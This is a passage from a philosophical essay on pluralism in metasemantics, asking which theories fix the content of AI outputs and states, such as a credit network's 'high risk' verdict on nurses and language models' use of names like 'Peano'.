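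They also say that more than one mechanism may fix content. Ownership works this way. People can come to own a house by buying it or by inheriting it, and the laws of sale and inheritance aren't rival theories of ownership. But if a buyer and an heir claim the same house, the law needs a rule for deciding between them. The verdict on the nurse is a dispute of this kind. Cappelen and Dever prefer whichever theory gives interpreters the most knowledge, and that preference could serve as the rule, so their pluralism doesn't have to leave such disputes open.

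The last part of their defence is specific to predication. Kripke's and Evans's theories both require an expression to track something in the world. Expressions can track Lucie and the property of being high risk, but the act of attributing that property to her has no third thing to track. Predication therefore needs a different sort of theory, and one based on function is a reasonable candidate.

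This is the strongest part of the defence, but it creates a new problem. If the output's function is to produce the judgement *that Lucie is high risk*, the function specifies Lucie and high risk, and the other two theories have nothing left to explain. To avoid this, Cappelen and Dever could describe the function more generally, as attributing whatever property the predicate denotes to whatever the name refers to. The function would then explain the attribution, and the other theories would explain what the name refers to and what the predicate denotes.

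### A different theory for each kind of expression

Moore (2022), in *Metasemantics, Moderate Inflationism, and Correspondence Truth*, separates two things that an account of truth conditions has to explain. The first is how simple items such as names come to make their contributions, and the second is how those contributions combine into the truth conditions of sentences. This division, which goes back to work by Hartry Field in 1972, makes mixing theories look harmless, because the second explanation uses only the contributions, not the account of where they came from.

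Suppose that in the verdict "Lucie is high risk", the name "Lucie" contributes the woman herself because she is the dominant source of the data. "High risk" contributes a function *f*, where *f*(*x*) = true if *x* is likely to default, because training on labelled files tied the output to that property. The verdict is true if and only if *f*(Lucie) = true. This condition includes nothing about data sources or labelled files, and it would be the same if a single theory accounted for both contributions.

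However, the two theories have to supply contributions that fit together. Suppose a stricter theory of the predicate says that the network has only ever sorted files, so its output denotes a property of files. Call the new function *h*, where *h*(*y*) = true if file *y* resembles the ones the assessors labelled "high risk". Lucie isn't a file, so *h*(Lucie) has no value and the verdict has no truth condition. The obvious repair is

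*g*(*x*) = *h*(the file under *x*'s name).

The verdict again has a truth condition, but a different one. If a clerk has put Anna's bank statements in Lucie's file, *g*(Lucie) can be true even though Lucie has never missed a payment. The parts combine, but into a claim about the documents in Lucie's file. A letter telling Lucie that she is unlikely to repay would make a different claim.

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) proposes such a division for language models. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature. The first is that models have only syntax. The second adds relations of meaning among expressions, but no reference to the world. The third adds reference through "world models", broad networks of related concepts inside the model. The fourth bases reference on communicative chains instead, and the fifth restricts reference to chatbots that have learned from human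 feedback. Søgaard defends a sixth, on which both internal and external causes can ground reference. He suggests that chains more naturally explain the reference of proper names, and world models that of words such as colour terms.

Søgaard's evidence for world models includes software that matches words across languages without a dictionary, by comparing the geometry of their vectors. He argues that this wouldn't work if models had learned only syntax and relations among expressions. Similar comparisons can match a language model's vectors with those of a system trained on images. Søgaard calls this sort of match *weak* referential semantics, because it connects words with another representation of the world rather than with the world itself, as strong referential semantics would.

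The distinction matters when the parts have to combine. In "Mars is red", a chain of speakers connects "Mars" to the planet. Suppose that the match connects "red" to a region in the space of image vectors. That region can contain the vector for a photograph of Mars, but not the planet itself. To get a truth condition, the theory must also connect the region to the colour of surfaces. The cameras that took the photographs could supply this connection, since what they record depends causally on those colours. Søgaard's division can therefore produce a truth condition, but only if colour words have more than weak reference.

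### Words about the world, states about text

Another way to share the work is to use one theory for words and another for internal states. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that Quentin Ruyant concluded in 2026 that language models represent appropriate linguistic production and not the world. Someone could accept this and still accept Mandelkern and Linzen's or Grindrod's case that the models' words are about the world.

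The words would then be about a mathematician, even though the state that produced them would be only about words. Something similar can happen when a typist copies a letter in a language she can't read. She pays attention only to the characters, but the letter may still be about a murder.

A worked example shows what the division costs. Suppose 100 sentences in a training set say who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Ninety say Peano and ten say Gödel. After pre-training on them, base model A gives "Peano" a probability of 0.9 and "Gödel" 0.1. Model B, which has learned less, gives each name 0.5. Using natural logarithms, their average penalties are

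A: −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.33

B: −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

If the models' states represent what people write, A's state is more accurate than B's. But if each model picks a name at random according to its probabilities, A's sentence is false 90% of the time and B's is false 50% of the time. A model that represents this text more accurately therefore produces false sentences about Peano more often.

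The sentence and the state have different subjects, so there is no contradiction here. We do lose a familiar kind of explanation. We often explain someone's true statements by her accurate beliefs about the subject, but we can't explain A's true sentences about topics other than the text this way. Instead, we have to say that A represents the text accurately and that the people who wrote it mostly had accurate beliefs about those topics. The same goes for a tuned model whose states represent only its raters' beliefs.

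A tuned model needs better information if its state misrepresents the facts, but the raters need it if the state correctly represents what they believe. A company might hire a specialist to redo the ratings in either case, so if the new ratings fixed the problem, that wouldn't show which interpretation was right.

Reynolds gives another reason to keep a sentence's content separate from the process that produced it. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a calibrated instrument whose logs and standards can expose an error, or from a text-only model that produces it because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only the first arrangement has what Reynolds calls corrective control, the ability to detect and repair new errors. Showing that a model's words refer therefore doesn't show that the model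 can detect its own errors.

Dividing the work between the theories is harder to defend for names that a model invents. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) assumes that linguistic content depends at least partly on the thoughts of the people communicating. If a model has no thoughts about Peano, the content of its word "Peano" has to depend on the thoughts of the people who wrote its training text. That is plausible for an old name, but not for one the model has just invented, like "Marion Starlight".

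### Different theories for different systems

Shea's own pluralism is about kinds of system. In the 2013 paper, he reviews the main theories of content and finds that each seems right about something. Correlation works fairly well for cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines, but badly for concepts, because words, pictures and other thoughts can all activate them. Theories based on inference have had little success except perhaps with logical words.

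Shea concludes that what gives a representation its content may differ from one kind of system to another, and that there may be no single property that all states with content share. He recommends starting with successful explanations in psychology and neuroscience and asking what content would have to be for each explanation to work. In a particular case, the answer may be that nothing has content. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* adopts the same approach. It asks which theory best accounts for the success of a particular experimental explanation, not which theory covers every case. It argues that teleosemantics is the best theory for research on decision-making in rhesus monkeys.

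Applied to AI, this would mean not expecting the same theory to work for SmartCredit, Othello-GPT and a robot. The idea is attractive because these systems learn in such different ways, and it is coherent as long as each system belongs to only one kind. But suppose a model answers questions and also controls a robot arm, and the same internal state is active when it writes "cup" and when it reaches for one. According to a theory suited to text predictors, the state may represent how people use "cup", but according to a theory suited to robots, it represents a cup. The pluralist could reply that theories should be matched to tasks rather than whole systems, but then has to explain how one state used for two tasks gets its content.

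Søgaard argues against the view that chatbots have reference and base models don't. He imagines a base model, A, that is so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes none of its parameters. The fine-tuned model, B, is then identical to A. Someone puts both on a website, and people copy them and then copy the copies. The view he opposes implies that only the copies descended from B understand language, which Søgaard finds absurd.

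An externalist can reply that a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. The comparison supports the externalist's view of reference, because reference is a relation to something outside the system. It gives much weaker support to the same view of understanding, which seems to be an ability, because A and B have all the same abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière, whom Søgaard counts among his opponents here, can accept that A and B differ in content without saying that only one understands.

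Søgaard gives another example against relying only on external causes. Two models train on the same sentence, in which Benny slams a door. Both then correctly complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but the first has associated doors with slamming and the second with Benny. Their words have the same history, yet the first model seems to understand better. This shows that causal history isn't a theory of understanding, but not that "door" refers to different things in the two outputs.

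Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, treats theories of meaning as describing three dimensions of semantic grounding, each a matter of degree, so he doesn't have to choose a single theory. Functional grounding comes from the roles that items play inside a system. Lyre's example is MuZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its states capture how a bishop moves, which is all that a bishop means in chess. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community's use of language, and causal grounding comes from connections with the things that words are about. Lyre concludes that language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding, and only indirect causal grounding, which comes through text that people wrote.

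These grades usefully summarize how a language model differs from a person, but they don't specify what its words refer to. Two systems could have the same three grades and use "Paris" for different cities. Lyre also groups causal theories of reference and teleosemantics under causal grounding, so the disagreement about the nurse would fall within one of his dimensions.

### Different theories for different purposes

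Chalmers, in *The Multiplicity of Meaning*, defends a broader pluralism. He thinks expressions have several sorts of meaning, because we want meaning to explain several things and no single property explains them all. Some philosophers would reply that one sort is the real one, because it is the most important or the most fundamental, or because it matches something in our psychology. Chalmers answers that importance depends on one's purposes, and he doubts that the psychology of language is tidy enough to single out one sort. He says the same about the content of mental states, and he recommends conducting debates about content without using the word "content".

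Chalmers, in *Eighteenth Excursus*, applies this approach to Millikan. She says she is describing what meaning is, not analysing our concept of it. Chalmers thinks she would do better to claim that teleological content explains many of the things meaning was supposed to explain. If it does, it doesn't matter whether it "really is" meaning. An intuition that a swamp creature could speak meaningfully would then be irrelevant, even if correct.

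Stich argued in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* (1992) that philosophers were pursuing several different projects under one name. One is to describe the everyday concept people use when they say what someone believes or hopes. Philosophers usually do this by proposing a definition and looking for counterexamples, which assumes that the concept has a definition. No everyday concept that psychologists had studied turned out to have one. Even an accurate description of the concept might not tell us much about representation. Many people's intuitive expectations about moving objects are closer to medieval physics than to Newton's, and describing those expectations doesn't tell us how objects move. Stich concluded that most people in the field had no coherent project that their methods could complete.

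He was too harsh if some of them were trying to explain how animals and machines succeed at tasks, not to analyze everyday concepts. But his criticism applies to arguments about AI that rest on what we would naturally say about an octopus or a deprivation chamber. Such cases may show how people use the word "refer" without showing which theory best explains what a model does.

The nurse's verdict can test pluralism about purposes. Suppose the network reproduces the labels on all 10,000 training files. It flags 1,000 people as high risk, including the 300 wrongly labelled nurses, and all its other labels are right.

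| What the output represents | Correct overall | Correct among the 1,000 it flags |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessors would say | 10,000 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Whether the person is high risk | 9,700 of 10,000 | 700 of 1,000 |

An engineer who wants to know why training produced these outputs may prefer the first reading, while a nurse who wants to know whether the bank has said something false about her needs the second. The verdict on her can be true on one reading and false on the other without contradiction.

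Moving from one reading to the other without noticing can mislead people. A bank might say that its network is 100% accurate, using the first reading, and then infer that everyone it flags is unlikely to repay, when 300 of them are good borrowers. Pluralism about purposes is therefore coherent only if each argument keeps to one content, which requires people to say which content they mean more often than they usually do.

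Nowak and Michaelson, in *Meta-metasemantics, or the Quest for the One True Metasemantics*, argue for pluralism about what determines the reference of words like "this" and "that". They start from two apparent platitudes: speakers are generally better placed than others to know what they have said, and speakers can be mistaken about it. Accounting for both in one theory is surprisingly hard.

In one of Nowak and Michaelson's examples, a player in a shell game waves vaguely at three shells and says "that one". If onlookers disagree about which shell she picked, they would naturally ask her, as we would expect if her intention determines what "that one" refers to. But suppose she points clearly at the shell on the left, and when it turns out to be empty, she protests that she meant the one on the right. Nobody will accept this, even if it is true. Here her gesture seems to matter more than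 her intention. Philosophers have responded with increasingly complicated theories that combine the two. Nowak and Michaelson suggest that there may be no single rule, and that which cases count as central can depend on the question we are asking.

Their careful argument covers "this" and "that", and they discuss only briefly whether it extends to other words that depend on context. It gives little reason to think that "Peano" gets its reference in different ways on different occasions. The argument may matter more for a coding agent that writes "I deleted that file". The user can ask the agent which file it meant, but it isn't clear that the agent has the special authority over its words that a person has.

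### Objections to sharing the work

One worry about pluralism is that it lets people choose whichever theory gives the answer they want. Suppose that in the verdict "Lucie is high risk", "Lucie" could refer to either Lucie or Anna, and "high risk" could mean likely to default, likely to default on a large sum, or what the assessors would call high risk. The verdict then has six possible truth conditions, and a bank that wants to defend it needs only one of them to be met.

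A pluralist can answer this objection by choosing the theory before looking at the verdict, for reasons that would also apply to other candidates. Reynolds similarly requires his own account of how systems correct errors to predict new cases without anyone redefining its terms. A pluralist who met such a requirement would have less freedom than the objection implies. Defenders of a single theory face a similar problem. Nowak and Michaelson complain that philosophers often call the examples that suit them "central" without saying why.

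Another objection is that if the things pluralists call content have nothing in common, there is no subject for them to be pluralists about. Someone who studies both riverbanks and financial banks doesn't thereby have a pluralist theory of banks. Chalmers can accept much of this, since he would willingly drop the word "content". Shea can't dismiss the objection as easily, because he thinks content is a real property of some systems and not just a useful way of describing them.

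But even if states with content share no single underlying property, they can share a role. At the start of the 2013 paper, Shea says that sentences and thoughts are both associated with a condition, and that whether the condition obtains makes an important difference to explanation. For internal states, the difference is often in what the system achieves. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* describes the key connection as between correct representation and successful behaviour. For example, bees that follow a correct dance find nectar. For sentences, the difference may be in what a reader learns. This shared role is enough to make a common subject, though a thinner one than most philosophers of mind have hoped for.

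A critic might also object that pluralism makes the facts depend on our interests. This is true of only some versions. A hiker's interests determine whether she buys a contour map or a road map, but not how high the hill is. Similarly, the engineer and the nurse choose different questions, but the bank's records determine the answers. The facts would depend on interests only if a question had no answer until someone found one convenient, which is closer to what pragmatists about content believe.

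### Looking for one theory

Instead of sorting cases between theories, we could look for a single theory that covers them all. Millikan's work is the best candidate, because her theories of words and of internal representations both rely on functions that come from past effects. People kept using "Peano" because it helped them talk about the same man, and training preserved a model's state because it helped the model predict text. One theory would then explain why, in the first row of the table, the word is about Peano and the state is about text.

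This is an advantage, but it doesn't settle the case of the nurse. The words "high risk" belong to a lineage in which people used them to talk about risk, while the weights that produce them have their present values because of the assessors' labels. Millikan's theory uses both kinds of history to determine content, and here they give different contents. Combining the rival theories therefore leaves their dispute unresolved within Millikan's theory, which still needs a rule for deciding which history matters to a classifier's output.

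Moore keeps the idea that the reference of words helps explain why sentences have their truth conditions, but gives up the attempt to reduce reference to a causal, informational or teleological relation. On his pluralist account, reference has a role that different relations can fill in different cases. This fits the examples of names and predicates well, but giving up on reduction creates a difficulty when the speaker is a machine. Nobody doubts that people refer to Peano, so we can ask afterwards which relation makes this possible. Whether a language model stands in the right relation is still in dispute, so a theory has to provide some test for it.

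### Content as the theorist's gloss

Pragmatists explain the theories' continuing disagreement differently. They think an internal state's content depends partly on the interests of the researcher describing it. Egan (2020) defends this view in *Content is pragmatic* while discussing Shea's theory, which favours whichever correlation explains the frog's success most directly. Egan replies that flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects occur together where frogs live, and that the frog exploits its brain state's correlations with all three equally. The explanation in terms of nutritious objects looks more direct only because we have already described the frog's task as getting food. In her view, "represents" is a convenient gloss on the facts about the frog, and we could leave it out without losing any explanation.

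Shea answers with the example of a rat that sets off from a certain place in a maze and finds food. A cell in its brain fires when the rat is at that place. Suppose the cell's firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor. The rat reached the food because of where it started, and the dot contributed nothing. Learning therefore reinforced the rat's behaviour because of the place, regardless of what interests a researcher. In the same way, an object tips the scales because of its mass, even if its volume correlates with its mass.

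Shea is right about the dot, and his example shows that causes can rule out many candidates without appeal to our interests. But he allows that causes may not decide between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, which leaves some room for Egan's view. He also hasn't fully answered her claim that we could do without the word "represents". He says we can tell which of the frog's results count as successes from the history that stabilised its behaviour, but not from correlations alone. But Egan could cite that history too without calling anything a representation. Chalmers's advice to argue without the word "content" seems sensible here, though Egan denies that her disagreement with Shea is only about a word.

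Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, offer a different argument for pragmatism, based on how neuroscientists now study large groups of neurons. Suppose two neurons respond to features *X* and *Y* as follows:

*n*₁ = ½*X* + ½*Y*

*n*₂ = ½*X* − ½*Y*.

Neither neuron alone reveals either feature, but together they reveal both, since *n*₁ + *n*₂ = *X* and *n*₁ − *n*₂ = *Y*. If the neurons' values are 4 and 2, for example, *X* is 6 and *Y* is 2. Similarly, researchers found that the same group of prefrontal cortex cells carried information about both motion and colour in monkeys that watched moving coloured dots. Hacohen and Vishne argue that a representation must have one content to the exclusion of others, and that only the researchers' explanatory interests, and nothing in nature, can pick out one of the two here. They count Egan and Rosa Cao among the defenders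 of pragmatic theories.

A naturalist can reply that the sum and the difference are two distinct features of the cells' activity, each with its own content. If one part of the brain responds to the sum and another to the difference, the distinction doesn't depend on anyone's interests. The reply is promising, but it depends on finding those parts. The same question arises for Othello-GPT, whose activations carry information about every square at once. Interventions on single squares suggest that the model uses the direction for each square separately.

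Pragmatism is most useful for the second row of the table. A researcher who studies how raters influence models can say that a tuned model's state represents the raters' beliefs, while one who wants better medical answers can say that it represents the tongue. On the pragmatist view, neither researcher has overlooked a fact. This would explain why the details of training don't seem to settle which of the two the state represents.

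The view can't explain all content, because a researcher who gives a state a gloss must have thoughts that are about something. Hacohen and Vishne accept this limit. They draw their conclusion only about the representations that neuroscientists describe, and they leave open whether people's thoughts have content of their own. Egan's argument likewise concerns internal states in cognitive science, not sentences in a public language. Someone could therefore be a pragmatist about SmartCredit's internal states and still hold that the words in the bank's letter get their meaning from their history. The nurse could then call the letter false, however the engineers prefer to describe the network that produced it.
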